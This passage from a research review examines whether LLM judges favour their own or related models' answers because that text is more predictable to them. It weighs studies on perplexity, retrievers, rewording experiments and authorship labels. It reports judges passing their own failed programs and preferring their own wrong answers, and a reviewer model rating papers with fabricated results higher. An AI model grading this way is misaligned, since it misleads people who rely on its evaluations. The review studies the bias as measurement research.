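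Length may also matter. Across all twelve judges, the programming ratio was 0.90 for the shortest quarter of a judge's own programs and 5.32 for the longest quarter. Long programs are harder to check, and a judge may be more likely to accept its own reasoning when the error is hard to find.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency*, asked seven judges to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to exam questions in 15 languages. When only one answer was in English, most judges leaned towards it, although the prompt told them to ignore the language. English text is usually more predictable to these models, so the researchers checked whether the judges were actually favouring low perplexity.

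The correlation between a judge's preference for an answer and that answer's relative perplexity was about −0.3 to −0.4, so differences in perplexity can account for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preferences. At the same difference in perplexity, M-Prometheus-14B, a multilingual judge model, was more likely to choose an English answer when the other answer was in Chinese than when both were in English. Adding language to a statistical model that already included perplexity improved its predictions most for languages with little training text, such as Yoruba.

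Zhou and colleagues' way of measuring perplexity limits what we can conclude about familiarity from this result. They first had the judge answer each question in its own words. GPT-4.1 then rewrote the two exam answers in the judge's style, and the researchers calculated perplexity only on the words that carried the substance. In one example, the exam answer "the action, apart from its effects, is morally permissible" became part of a sentence modelled on the judge's own reply. This was meant to measure how surprising the content was without penalising an unfamiliar style. But if the familiarity hypothesis is right, an unfamiliar style is one of the things that should lower a judge's rating. The perplexities also came from the rewritten answers, but the judge read the originals.

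Perplexity is hard to compare between languages, even within one model. Suppose a model gives a word a probability of 0.01. The word's perplexity is 100 if it is a single token, but only about 3.2 per token if the model splits it into four tokens and the last three are certain once the first is known. Models tend to split words into more tokens in languages with little training text, so two answers with equal perplexity may not be equally easy for the model. Zhou and colleagues warn that noise in their perplexities may have made the remaining language effect look too large.

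### Adding predictability to a statistical model

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) studied whether judges favour other models from their own family, as when one Qwen model judges another. They used four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. For each of 194 prompts, a judge from each family compared the answers from every pair of families in both orders, which gave 9,312 judgements (194 prompts × 6 pairs × 2 orders × 4 judges). No judge saw its own answers, so the study tests favouritism towards related models rather than self-preference in the strict sense.

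The researchers found that an obvious measure of this favouritism, how much more a judge supports its own family's answers than the others, mostly reflects answer quality. The Qwen judge supported Qwen answers more than the others by 0.160 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the Yi judge showed almost no difference (−0.004). But Qwen's answers were the strongest overall and Yi's the weakest. Across the four families, the measure had a correlation of 0.95 with answer quality.

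Awuni and colleagues therefore compared different judges of the same answers. Qwen answers received average support of 0.620 from the Qwen judge and 0.544 from the other three. Yi answers received 0.497 from the Yi judge and 0.421 from the others. The gap was 0.076 in both cases and averaged 0.067 over all four families. A similar check would improve the evidence on GPT-4. If other judges also disagreed with voters mostly when the vote went against GPT-4, its high score would reflect the quality of its answers or errors by voters.

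Answers from a judge's own model family were much easier for it to predict. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for same-family answers and −1.38 for others, or perplexities of about 2 and 4. The researchers then fitted a statistical model of how much support an answer received, controlling for length, style and estimated quality. Belonging to the judge's family had a coefficient of 0.299, which multiplies the odds of support by about 1.35. When they also controlled for how predictable each answer was to the judge, the coefficient fell to 0.116, which multiplies the odds by about 1.12.

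Controlling for predictability reduced the family coefficient by 61%, while controls for quality, similarity of style and length barely changed it. In a smaller set of comparisons where two human annotators agreed on the result, adding their verdict raised the coefficient from 0.370 to 0.382. Predictability is therefore much more closely connected to family preference than these other factors are. The coefficient that remained after controlling for predictability was still statistically significant (p = 0.006), so this measure of predictability did not account for all of the preference.

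The judges were rather unreliable, which makes the exact figures less certain. In 55% of comparisons, the judge chose a different winner when Awuni and colleagues reversed the order of the answers. They counted these cases as ties, which removes the advantage of position but also hides any preference for related models in those comparisons.

### What adjusting for perplexity can show

According to the familiarity hypothesis, perplexity is a mediator, meaning that authorship raises the mark by lowering perplexity. If so, the effect of authorship should shrink when researchers adjust for perplexity, as it did in the study of families. But it can also shrink when perplexity has no effect on the marks.

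Suppose a judge adds one point to any answer that opens with a caveat, as GPT-4's list of blue items did. Models from the judge's family open with one in 80 of 100 answers and other models in 20 of 100, so the family's answers score 0.6 points higher on average. Suppose also that the answers with caveats are exactly the ones the judge finds predictable. The family and the other models then receive equal marks within both the predictable and the unpredictable answers. Adjusting for predictability therefore removes the whole 0.6 points, even though the judge was rewarding caveats and would give the same marks if they were reworded to be surprising.

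An adjustment can also remove too little. Suppose now that the judge adds a point for predictability and for nothing else, and that 80 of the family's 100 answers and 20 of the others' 100 are predictable. The researcher's measure of predictability puts one answer in five in the wrong group. It classes 68 of the family's answers as predictable, of which 64 are, and 32 of the other models' answers, of which 16 are. Within this group, the family's answers still score higher by 0.94 − 0.50 = 0.44 points, and the gap is the same among answers classed as unpredictable. Predictability explains all of the family's 0.60-point advantage, but adjusting for this measure reduces it only to 0.44 points.

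The 61% fall doesn't mean that familiarity causes 61% of family preference. As Awuni and colleagues point out, a common cause may make an answer both predictable and appealing to the judge, and familiarity may also reflect quality that the judge is right to value. The percentage is also hard to interpret because the statistical model's coefficients are on a log-odds scale, where adding a predictor can change the other coefficients even if the predictors are unrelated. This usually makes the coefficients larger, so it probably doesn't explain the fall.

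Matching texts by perplexity can also create an unfair comparison. When a judge's own answer is no more predictable to it than another model's, the judge's answer may be unusually odd or the other model's unusually conventional, and either could affect the marks. This problem applies to the equal win rates that Wataoka and colleagues found and to the ratios above 1 in Pombal and colleagues' study.

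Adjusting for perplexity is still a useful test of the familiarity hypothesis. If the family coefficient had not changed after adjusting for a good measure of predictability, it would have been hard to argue that familiarity causes most of the preference. The coefficient instead fell sharply, which supports familiarity or something closely connected to it, such as shared habits of style. Separating these explanations requires editing the wording of the texts.

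### What an average leaves out

A single perplexity figure may also not reflect what a judge responds to. If a model gives every word in a 200-word answer a probability of 0.8, the perplexity is 1.25. If it instead gives one word, such as the dose of a medicine, a probability of 0.001, the perplexity rises only to about 1.29, yet the judge might accept or reject the answer because of that word. In a short statement of the kind that psychologists use, one surprising word would raise the perplexity much more.

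Two answers can also have the same perplexity when one is slightly unexpected throughout and the other is conventional except for a few strange words. People might find the first harder to read and the second harder to believe. Nobody has established which kind of surprise, if either, lowers a judge's ratings. In computer code, brackets and repeated names are so predictable that they may dominate the average, even though whether a program works can depend on one symbol.

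Awuni and colleagues calculated predictability from only the first 400 characters of each answer, roughly the opening paragraph. This may be a good choice if judges react strongly to how an answer begins, but it leaves out the conclusion of a long answer. They have not tested whether using more of the text would change the 61% figure.

Perplexity also depends on context. Wataoka and colleagues calculated the perplexity of each answer given only the user's question, but the judge reads the answers one after the other, after a set of instructions. Words that appear in the first answer become more predictable in the second, as the experiments on copying suggest. The judges in that study also wrote a paragraph of explanation before their verdict, so any effect of predictability had to persist through that explanation or act by shaping it.

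Researchers could avoid some of these problems by recording the probability the judge assigns to every word in the prompt it sees. They could then check whether improbable words in the opening, in the main claims or among the ordinary connecting words best predict the marks. They could also record how predictable the same words are to other models. If a judge's marks correlate with its own probabilities no more strongly than with another model's, the judge is probably rewarding conventional writing rather than the familiarity of its own style.

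## Experiments that change the wording and keep the content

Researchers can test whether predictability itself affects a judge's score by rewording an answer without changing its claims. This is the closest that research on models can come to printing a statement in a clearer font or making a saying rhyme. It is more like rhyme, because changing the font leaves the words the same. A language model receives only text, so researchers can make a passage easier for it to predict only by changing the passage or what comes before it. Rewording may also change the answer's quality or remove signs of who wrote it, so a change in the score could have more than one cause.

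### Search models and rewritten documents

The most detailed study of this kind concerns search engines, which rank documents using a retriever, a model that scores how relevant each document is to a query. Developers usually build a retriever by taking a language model such as BERT, which learned to fill in missing words, and training it further on queries paired with relevant documents. Many retrievers rank a document higher after a large language model has rewritten it, even though its meaning is the same. Researchers call this source bias.

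Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity-Trap*, proposed that low perplexity causes source bias. They had Llama 2 rewrite documents at several temperatures. At low temperatures the model keeps to its most probable words, so the rewrites have lower perplexity, and the ANCE retriever gave them higher relevance scores on average. The correlation between perplexity and score was below −0.8 in all three collections tested, but it uses averages at a handful of temperatures, which hide most of the variation between documents.

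To check that the rewrites kept the meaning, three people compared 20 of them with their originals for each collection and temperature. They nearly always judged the rewrite and the original equally relevant to the query. The researchers measured perplexity with BERT, which predicts each hidden word from the words on both sides, rather than with the retrievers themselves.

Individual documents are harder to compare, because their meaning can affect both perplexity and relevance. A chatty post is easier to predict than a research paper, for example, and may also be less relevant to a scientific query. Wang and colleagues set out these influences in a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect:

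- source (human or language model) → perplexity
- meaning of the document → perplexity
- meaning of the document and query → true relevance → relevance score
- perplexity → relevance score

To estimate the last arrow, they used a two-stage regression. The first stage predicts perplexity from the source alone, which is 1 for a rewrite and 0 for a human original. The second stage predicts the relevance score from that predicted perplexity. Leaving out constant terms, the equations are

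perplexity = b₁ × source + remainder

score = b₂ × predicted perplexity + remainder

Here b₂ is the estimated effect of perplexity on the score. Because there are only two sources, it comes down to a ratio:

b₂ = (mean score of rewrites − mean score of originals) / (mean perplexity of rewrites − mean perplexity of originals)

For the retriever TAS-B on a general collection of queries, rewriting at temperature zero lowered the perplexity measure by 0.44, and b₂ was −0.81. The rewrites therefore scored about 0.36 points higher than the originals (−0.44 × −0.81).

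The main results include 18 estimates, one for each of six retrievers in each of three collections. Sixteen were negative, and 10 of those were statistically significant. Five of the significant estimates came from the general collection, four from a medical one and one from a collection of scientific articles. ANCE's scores had followed temperature closely in all three collections, but its estimate was significant only in the general one.

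The method's main weakness is its assumption that rewriting affects the score only through perplexity. The ratio's numerator is the source bias, and under this assumption all of it is due to perplexity. But a rewrite may also be shorter, better organised or more specific in its vocabulary. If a retriever gave higher scores to text with any of these qualities, b₂ would still be negative.

Wang and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect an effect of perplexity. Training adjusts a model to reduce a measure of error, called a loss. They compared the loss for predicting words with the loss for retrieval, and looked at how each changes with the document's embedding, the list of numbers by which the retriever represents it. Under certain assumptions,

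gradient of retrieval loss = K × gradient of prediction loss

where every entry in K is positive and the multiplication is entry by entry. A change to the embedding that makes the document easier to predict then also raises its relevance score. The proof assumes, among other things, that retrieval training leaves the link between embeddings and words intact. It applies to models that fill in missing words, not to those that write from left to right, as most LLM judges do.

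The proposed correction subtracts the estimated effect:

corrected score = score − b₂ × perplexity

Because b₂ is usually negative, this adds points to documents that are hard to predict. The researchers estimated b₂ from only 128 examples. On the general collection, the correction reduced TAS-B's bias towards rewrites from 49% to 10% without making its rankings worse. It overcorrected with ANCE, turning a 21% bias towards rewrites into a 35% bias towards human text, and it made BERT's rankings of medical documents clearly worse. The reductions in bias are weak evidence about its cause, because human documents usually have higher perplexity, and adding points for perplexity would favour them whatever the cause was.

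### A preference that depends on training

Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reattached BERT's word-predicting layer to each retriever to measure how predictable passages were to it. They counted how often the retriever gave the more predictable of two matched passages the higher relevance score. This happened about 50% of the time or less for every retriever tested, and 42% of the time for Contriever on a collection of scientific claims. The layer was designed for the original BERT, so its measurements may be inaccurate for retrievers that have been trained further.

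Xion and Nejdl found that training data could reverse a retriever's preference. Before relevance training, Contriever favoured human versions of the scientific texts by 20%. After training on MS MARCO, a widely used set of queries and passages, it favoured the rewrites by 26%. On another collection, training on human passages led to a strong preference for human text, while training on Llama 2's rewrites of those passages led to a preference for rewrites.

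Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*. Passages marked as relevant in MS MARCO tend to have lower perplexity than the rest, so a retriever can learn that predictable text is usually relevant. Unkelbach's participants similarly learned whether easy-to-process statements tended to be true or false. But across about 58 million pairs of queries and documents, the correlation between perplexity and relevance score was no stronger than −0.033, which accounts for about 0.1% of the variation in scores. Perplexity could still matter when two documents have the same content, since most of the variation in scores presumably comes from differences in topic.

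This research makes it plausible that training can make a model score predictable text more highly. It doesn't show that this causes self-preference in judges, because retrievers don't write answers and so have no text of their own to favour, and they score relevance rather than truth or quality.

### Replacing two words

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, edited answers that the judges had written. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and explained their choices, and each model then compared its own answers with those of the other models. The questions have known correct options, so the researchers could pick out the cases in which the judge's answer was wrong and the other model's was right. They call it harmful self-preference when the judge chooses its own answer in such a case.

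Another model then replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. Harmful self-preference fell, and the judges became worse at identifying their own answers. The table gives results for four judges that the researchers added to the original five. The columns on correct choices cover only cases where the judge's own answer was wrong.

| Judge | Correct choices before edit | Correct choices after edit | Own answer identified before edit | Own answer identified after edit |
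| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

Three of these judges still chose their own wrong answer about two thirds of the time. Some of those choices may be comprehension errors rather than self-preference, since a judge that misread the passage when answering may misread it again when judging.

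Edits that made the judge's answer worse would also have increased correct choices, because the edited answer was always the wrong one in these cases. Mahbub and Feng therefore had the judges compare answers by two other models, and the same edits changed the judges' choices much less. In 2,500 comparisons, human raters showed no detectable preference between the original and edited versions. The edits could still turn some of a judge's correct choices into wrong ones. When the researchers included cases in which the judge's own answer was right, overall accuracy rose for six of the nine judges but fell slightly for DeepSeek-V3.

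Mahbub and Feng attribute the fall in bias to weaker self-recognition. Judges were much more likely to choose a wrong answer of their own when they identified it as theirs (a correlation of 0.63). But the familiarity hypothesis predicts the same results. Some tools for detecting machine-written text work because a small edit tends to change a text's perplexity more for the model that wrote it than for other models. Replacing two words could therefore make an answer less predictable to its author but hardly less so to other judges. The researchers chose their edits with these tools in mind but did not measure perplexity.

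Some of their results are hard to explain by self-recognition. Mistral gained the most from the edits, although it rarely identified its own answers even before them. In a separate test, another model restyled computer programs without changing their output. When Llama-3.3-70B compared its own faulty programs with correct ones by GPT-3.5 Turbo, its correct choices rose from 23% to 55% after the restyling, while the rate at which it identified its own code stayed at about 14%. The sample was probably only about 22 programs, judging by the percentages. Asking a model whether it wrote something may also miss whatever recognition affects its verdict.

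### Paraphrasing the other answer

Mahbub and Feng next had each judge paraphrase the other model's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own words. This should have made the correct answer more predictable to the judge, and the familiarity hypothesis implies that the judge should then have chosen it more often. Instead, harmful self-preference and self-recognition both increased.

The researchers conclude that a judge favours the answer it agrees with once style no longer separates the answers. This fits the coherence explanation, in which the weights that produced a wrong answer also make it look right. But the judge presumably already agreed with its own answer before the paraphrase, so agreement alone doesn't explain why the bias grew. A judge may also paraphrase an answer badly when it disagrees with it. The reported human ratings cover only the synonym edits, so they can't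 rule this out.

In another test, the researchers paired the correct option with an explanation by the judge, and the judge's original wrong option with an explanation by the other model. The three stronger judges then chose the correct option more often, while the weaker ones chose it less often. A stronger judge's own explanation could therefore outweigh its earlier choice. However, explanations contain arguments as well as style, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of wording. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeats the experiments with synonyms and paraphrases as part of a wider check on how researchers measure self-preference.

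### Giving both answers the same style

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in a shared style, either attractive or humorous. They measured bias as the judge's win rate for its own answers minus the win rate that a panel of other models gave the same answers. These are the examples they report, in percentage points:

| Judge | Shared style | Bias before | Bias after |
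| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Attractive | 18.7 | 7.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Attractive | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Humorous | 8.4 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Humorous | 2.0 | 1.2 |

A win rate based on 500 comparisons has a standard error of about two percentage points, so only the change for Llama-3.1-8B is clearly too large to be due to chance.

DeepSeek-V3 may have improved the weaker answer in each pair, but that wouldn't easily explain the fall in bias. Chen and colleagues model the probability that a judge chooses its own answer as

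P = σ(quality gap + bias)

where σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two answers are equally good, a bias of 0.5 raises this probability from 50% to 62%. If the judge's own answer is better by 2, the same bias raises it only from 88% to 92%. Making the answers more equal in quality should therefore have made the measured bias larger.

The rewriting may still have changed what the answers claimed. The researchers plotted embeddings of the answers before and after rewriting, and the two sets largely overlapped. This suggests that the answers as a group kept their subject matter, but an individual answer could have lost an error or a useful detail. The researchers did not report perplexity or self-recognition. A shared style probably makes the author harder to identify and also brings the two answers' perplexities closer together, so either change could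 explain the result.

Chen and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same collection of conversations. Llama's bias fell from 10.5 to 2.1 points and Qwen's from 2.1 to 1.1. The developers' own chat versions, which were trained separately, had biases of 6.1 and 7.6 points. Shared training probably makes each model's text more predictable to the other, but it may also give them the same standard for a good answer.

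### Polishing human papers

*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated peer review at a machine learning conference. DeepSeek-R1 reviewed 100 papers by humans and 100 by language models on the same topics. It gave the model-written papers an average of 6.21 out of 10 and the human papers 5.94, even though the models had made up their experimental results. In the 15 pairs where DeepSeek-R1 scored the model-written paper furthest above the human one, human annotators preferred the human paper 57% of the time and the model-written one 33%.

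The researchers then had a language model polish human-written papers paragraph by paragraph, changing the phrasing but not the content. After 40% polishing, the average score rose by 0.25 points, from 5.69 to 5.94, just below the acceptance threshold of 6. For comparison, rejected human-written papers gained 0.36 points when a model revised them in response to their reviews.

Polishing may well have made the papers clearer, which would justify higher scores. The main text reports neither human ratings of the polished papers nor their perplexity. It does report that polishing made the papers more like model-written ones in length and variety of vocabulary. That similarity could raise scores if the reviewer favours text that looks like its own, whether or not the text is easy for it to predict.

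These features are also no substitute for measuring perplexity. The model-written papers had a higher proportion of distinct words (0.43 against 0.26), which might make them harder to predict. Part of that difference arises because they were shorter, and longer texts repeat words more often.

### An experiment that would separate ease from authorship

None of these experiments on judges reported perplexity before and after an edit. To separate the effect of ease from that of authorship, researchers would need to make an answer less predictable while keeping its author recognisable, and to make the author harder to recognise while keeping the answer as predictable as before.

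Researchers could take an answer the judge wrote and reword it many times without changing its claims. Some versions would keep the usual features of the judge's writing, such as an opening caveat and a particular layout, but replace ordinary words with less expected ones. Others would drop those features and use bland, conventional prose that is still predictable to the judge. The researchers would calculate each version's perplexity in the exact prompt used for judging. In separate conversations, they would ask the judge whether it had written the text.

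They could then choose versions for each row of the table. The marks are invented, on the assumption that either ease or authorship adds one point.

| Version of the answer | Predictable to the judge | Recognised as its own | Mark if only ease matters | Mark if only authorship matters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original wording | Yes | Yes | 8 | 8 |
| Unexpected words, usual habits | No | Yes | 7 | 8 |
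| Conventional prose, no usual habits | Yes | No | 8 | 7 |
| Unexpected words, no usual habits | No | No | 7 | 7 |

The second and third rows distinguish between the explanations. If both ease and authorship matter, the last version should receive the lowest mark. Agreement with the content can't explain differences between the rows, because every version makes the same claims. Quality could still explain them, since unexpected words may read badly. Human raters and judges from other model families would therefore need to mark the same versions.

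The experiment might fail if a judge recognizes its own writing by how predictable the text is. Few versions would then fit the second and third rows, and some might be placed there only because of errors in measuring recognition. Repeating the recognition question would reveal many of these errors.

No published experiment seems to have crossed predictability with recognisable authorship in this way. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) changed the stated author of identical texts, and the judges' scores shifted. This shows that stated authorship affects scores when the wording is fixed, but it doesn't show whether ease of processing has its own effect. To compare models with people in the illusory truth experiments, researchers would also have to reword short true and false statements and ask the judge whether each one is true.

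## Experiments that separate authorship from quality and familiarity

Researchers can also study authorship without rewording anything. They can train a model to recognise its own text, replace its answer with an equally bad one from another model, or tell a judge who wrote each text. Few of these experiments measured how predictable the texts were, so they mostly provide indirect evidence about the familiarity hypothesis.

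### Training models to recognise their own text

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng tested whether models favour their own text because they recognise it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarise news articles, then showed each model one of its own summaries alongside one by another model or a person. In separate prompts, they asked the model which summary was better and which one it had written.

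GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time. It also preferred its own summaries more strongly than people did. Human raters chose GPT-4's summary over GPT-3.5's only 57% of the time, and over Llama 2's 63% of the time.

To test whether recognising their own text causes models to prefer it, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. After 500 training examples, both models were more than 90% accurate. Across the trained models, preference for their own summaries rose roughly linearly with recognition. As controls, the researchers trained the same models on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the summaries' length, vowel count or readability.

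The control models fell on the same line, which Panickssery and colleagues take as a sign that training for recognition did not create the link between recognition and preference. Attention to length could also explain the result. Both questions ask the model to choose one of two summaries, so a model that has learned to attend to length may choose the longer one both times. If its own summaries are usually longer, its recognition and preference scores will rise together, even though neither causes the other.

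The models' choices also often depended on the order of the summaries. Before training, GPT-3.5 reversed its preference 58% of the time when the researchers swapped the summaries, and Llama 2 did so 89% of the time. Averaging over both orders removes the effect of position, but the remaining signal is weak and comes from the only two models the researchers trained. They acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes preference.

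### Outputs that a judge claims as its own

Pombal and colleagues also recorded whether nine open judges recognised their own outputs, and calculated the self-preference ratio separately for the outputs the judges recognised and those they didn't. A ratio of 1 again means no self-preference.

| Benchmark | Ratio, recognised (95% interval) | Ratio, not recognised (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
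| IFEval | 1.16 (1.06 to 1.29) | 1.09 (0.99 to 1.21) |
| HealthBench | 1.01 (0.99 to 1.03) | 0.78 (0.67 to 0.94) |
| LiveCodeBench | 1.88 (1.75 to 2.02) | 0.72 (0.67 to 0.78) |

The difference is large for programming. Judges were lenient with failed programs that they recognised as their own, but they judged their other failed programs more strictly than those of unrelated models. Actual authorship can't explain this difference, because the judges had written both groups.

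However, the judges' answers determined which group a program fell into. A judge might label a program as its own because it looks correct, and pass it for the same reason. Recognition and leniency would then be correlated even if recognition had no effect on the verdict.

### Equally wrong answers by another model

A judge that prefers its own wrong answer to a correct one may simply be unable to tell which is right, as with Mahbub and Feng's reading questions. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* corrects for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, while keeping the correct answer the same:

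excess = P(judge votes for its own wrong answer) − P(judge votes for another model's wrong answer)

If several other models also got the question wrong, the researchers averaged over their answers. On open-ended tasks, where no answer is strictly wrong, they used answers that other models had judged the worse of the two.

Qwen2.5-72B got 50 test questions wrong on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. When it later compared its wrong answers with correct ones, it gave its own an average probability of 62.0%. That was 19.3 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers, which must therefore have averaged about 42.7%. Subtracting this baseline removes 68.9% (42.7/62.0) of what had looked like self-preference.

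The researchers repeated this for 54 combinations of model and dataset, using the designs of four earlier studies, including those by Panickssery, by Mahbub and Feng, and by Chen and their colleagues. The excess remained significantly above zero in 28 of the 54.

They also report a figure of 89.6%, but describe it in two ways. The abstract seems to use it for the share of self-preference covered by the results that remained significant. The introduction and conclusion use it for the average share that evaluator uncertainty accounts for, which leaves only 10.4% as possible self-preference. The results table supports the second reading, since the reduction averages 89.6% over all the results except four on news summaries.

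That average weights every result equally, and some reductions exceed 100% because the judge favoured other models' wrong answers over its own. The average is therefore a poor guide to any particular judge. Among the Qwen models, for example, the excess on MMLU rose steadily with size.

| Judge | Vote for own wrong answer | Vote for another model's wrong answer | Excess | Questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
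| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.9% | 51.1% | 2.8 | 173 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.8% | 42.5% | 10.3 | 111 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 60.0% | 47.1% | 12.9 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 67.6% | 50.5% | 17.1 | 66 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 | 50 |

A judge may favour its own wrong answer simply because it still agrees with that answer. To check this, the researchers repeated the comparison using only other models' answers that contained the same mistake. The results were similar, though less precise. Agreement with the final answer therefore can't explain all of the excess, although the judge may still rate its own reasoning as more convincing.

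On the news summaries, by contrast, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 voted for their own inferior summaries about 18 to 23 percentage points less often than for other models' inferior summaries. This casts doubt on how much self-preference there was in the 2024 experiment, which used the same task. But the summaries that GPT-5 judged inferior weren't necessarily equally bad. If the other models' inferior summaries tended to be only slightly worse than the ones they lost to, the judges had good reason to vote for them more often.

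The researchers also compared the entropy of the judges' votes, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when a judge gives both answers 50%. A judge's average entropy on its own wrong answers correlated strongly (0.85) with its average entropy on other models' wrong answers. They take this as further evidence that uncertainty explains much of the apparent bias. But entropy doesn't depend on which answer the judge favours. Votes of 62.0% and 42.7% have nearly equal entropies (0.96 and 0.98 bits), even though the judge favours the wrong answer in only one of them.

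*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared answers of similar quality instead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave answers from 20 models scores out of 10, and the researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. They measured how often each judge chose its own answer from such a pair and subtracted a baseline that excluded the judge's answers. More capable models often showed more self-preference, as the larger Qwen models did on MMLU.

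Errors in the quality scores could produce part of this pattern. GPT-5's and Gemini's scores for the same answer differed by an average of 0.54 points, more than twice the threshold for calling two answers equal. If answers from a strong model and a weak one receive the same imprecise score, the strong model's answer is probably slightly better. A capable judge that detects the difference may then look biased.

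### Eight judges ranking the same answers

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, controlled for quality by keeping the answer fixed and changing the judge. Eight recent models answered 620 questions from practising US physicians, and each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing who had written them. The researchers measured self-preference as

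self-preference = (average rank from the other seven judges) − (rank from the model that wrote the answer)

All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 positions. The table shows four of the judges. The ranks in the middle columns were calculated from the reported win rates and overall ranks.

| Model | Average rank from itself | Average rank from the others | Self-preference |
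| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |

Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing answers, but much of this was deserved, since the other judges also ranked them highly. Qwen3.5-122B usually placed its own answers in the bottom half, but still higher than the other judges did. A simple count of wins would have overstated Claude's bias and missed Qwen's.

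The measure slightly overstates the effect, because a judge that moves its own answer up also pushes other answers down. If every judge raises its own answer by g places, the other seven fall by an average of g/7, and the measure gives g + g/7. An average of 1.22 therefore corresponds to a rise of about 1.07 places.

The effect persisted when the researchers removed the grading criteria (1.26 positions). It was smaller in simulated consultations with patients, between 0.53 and 0.62 positions.

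Ansari and colleagues have not finished comparing the rankings with physicians' judgements. If a model's standard for a good medical answer differs from the other models' standards, it will probably write answers that meet its own standard and then rank them highly. The other seven judges' rankings are a common point of comparison, but they may be wrong.

The medical study measures something different from the earlier study, which found that evaluator uncertainty accounts for about 90% of self-preference, so the two may not conflict as much as they appear to. The earlier study considers only cases in which the judge's answer was worse and tests whether another model's bad answer would have received as many votes. The medical study also includes good answers and uses newer models. Random errors by an uncertain judge would not consistently favor its own answers, so they can't easily explain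 why all eight judges favored theirs.

### Selections without a writing style

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, each of ten models made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a shared pool of 200 ready-made sentences describing events, characters, settings or styles. The same models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence and two other qualities. Because the models chose sentences rather than writing them, the judges had no writing of their own to recognise.

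The models' choices were still distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average ratings than those of other models. Some models made better selections than others, so the researchers adjusted statistically for the quality of each model's selections and how strictly each judge marked. After this adjustment, judges rated their own selections 0.181 points higher on average. When the researchers excluded Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, the effect fell to 0.003 points, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

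These two judges gave nearly all selections similar scores. A judge that gives every selection a 6 also gives a 6 to its own weak ones. The statistical model predicts lower scores for weak selections, so these 6s appear in its estimates as favouritism. Excluding the two judges is therefore reasonable, though it changes the conclusion.

Although the average effect was near zero, some judges may have favoured their own selections while others marked them down. When the researchers kept all ten judges and allowed the effect to differ between them, its standard deviation across judges was between 0.41 and 0.63 points, depending on the quality rated.

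The researchers take the missing effect as evidence against the familiarity hypothesis. They argue that each judge's own selections should be the most familiar to it, because each model chooses in a distinctive way. But they didn't measure perplexity, and the sentences a model chooses aren't necessarily predictable to it. A reader, for example, might choose the strangest sentences in the pool because they would make the best story.

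Unlike the answers in most self-preference experiments, the selections also contained no text written by the judge, and the researchers shuffled the sentences before each rating. The judge's own selections may therefore have been hardly more predictable to it than the others. If so, the familiarity hypothesis also predicts no self-preference.

The result counts more against the idea that models favour their own answers because they judge them by the same standards they used to produce them. Each model had picked the sentences it considered most useful for a story, but the remaining eight judges did not, on average, rate their own choices more highly. Even this isn't decisive, because the most useful sentences may not be the most original or coherent ones.

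### Labels on identical selections

Next, the researchers paired each judge's own selections with selections by other models that the judge had rated similarly. They then showed the judge every selection twice, labelled once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model", so half of the labels were false.

With the "own" label, the judge's actual selections received an average rating of 4.92, and other models' selections received 4.91. With the "other" label, the averages were 4.50 and 4.48. The label changed ratings by about 0.43 points, while the true source made almost no difference.

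The next table compares some judges' ratings with the ones they gave the same selections without a label. The average covers all ten judges.

| Judge | Change with "own" label | Change with "other" label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +0.13 | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 |
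| Average of all ten | +0.15 | −0.28 |

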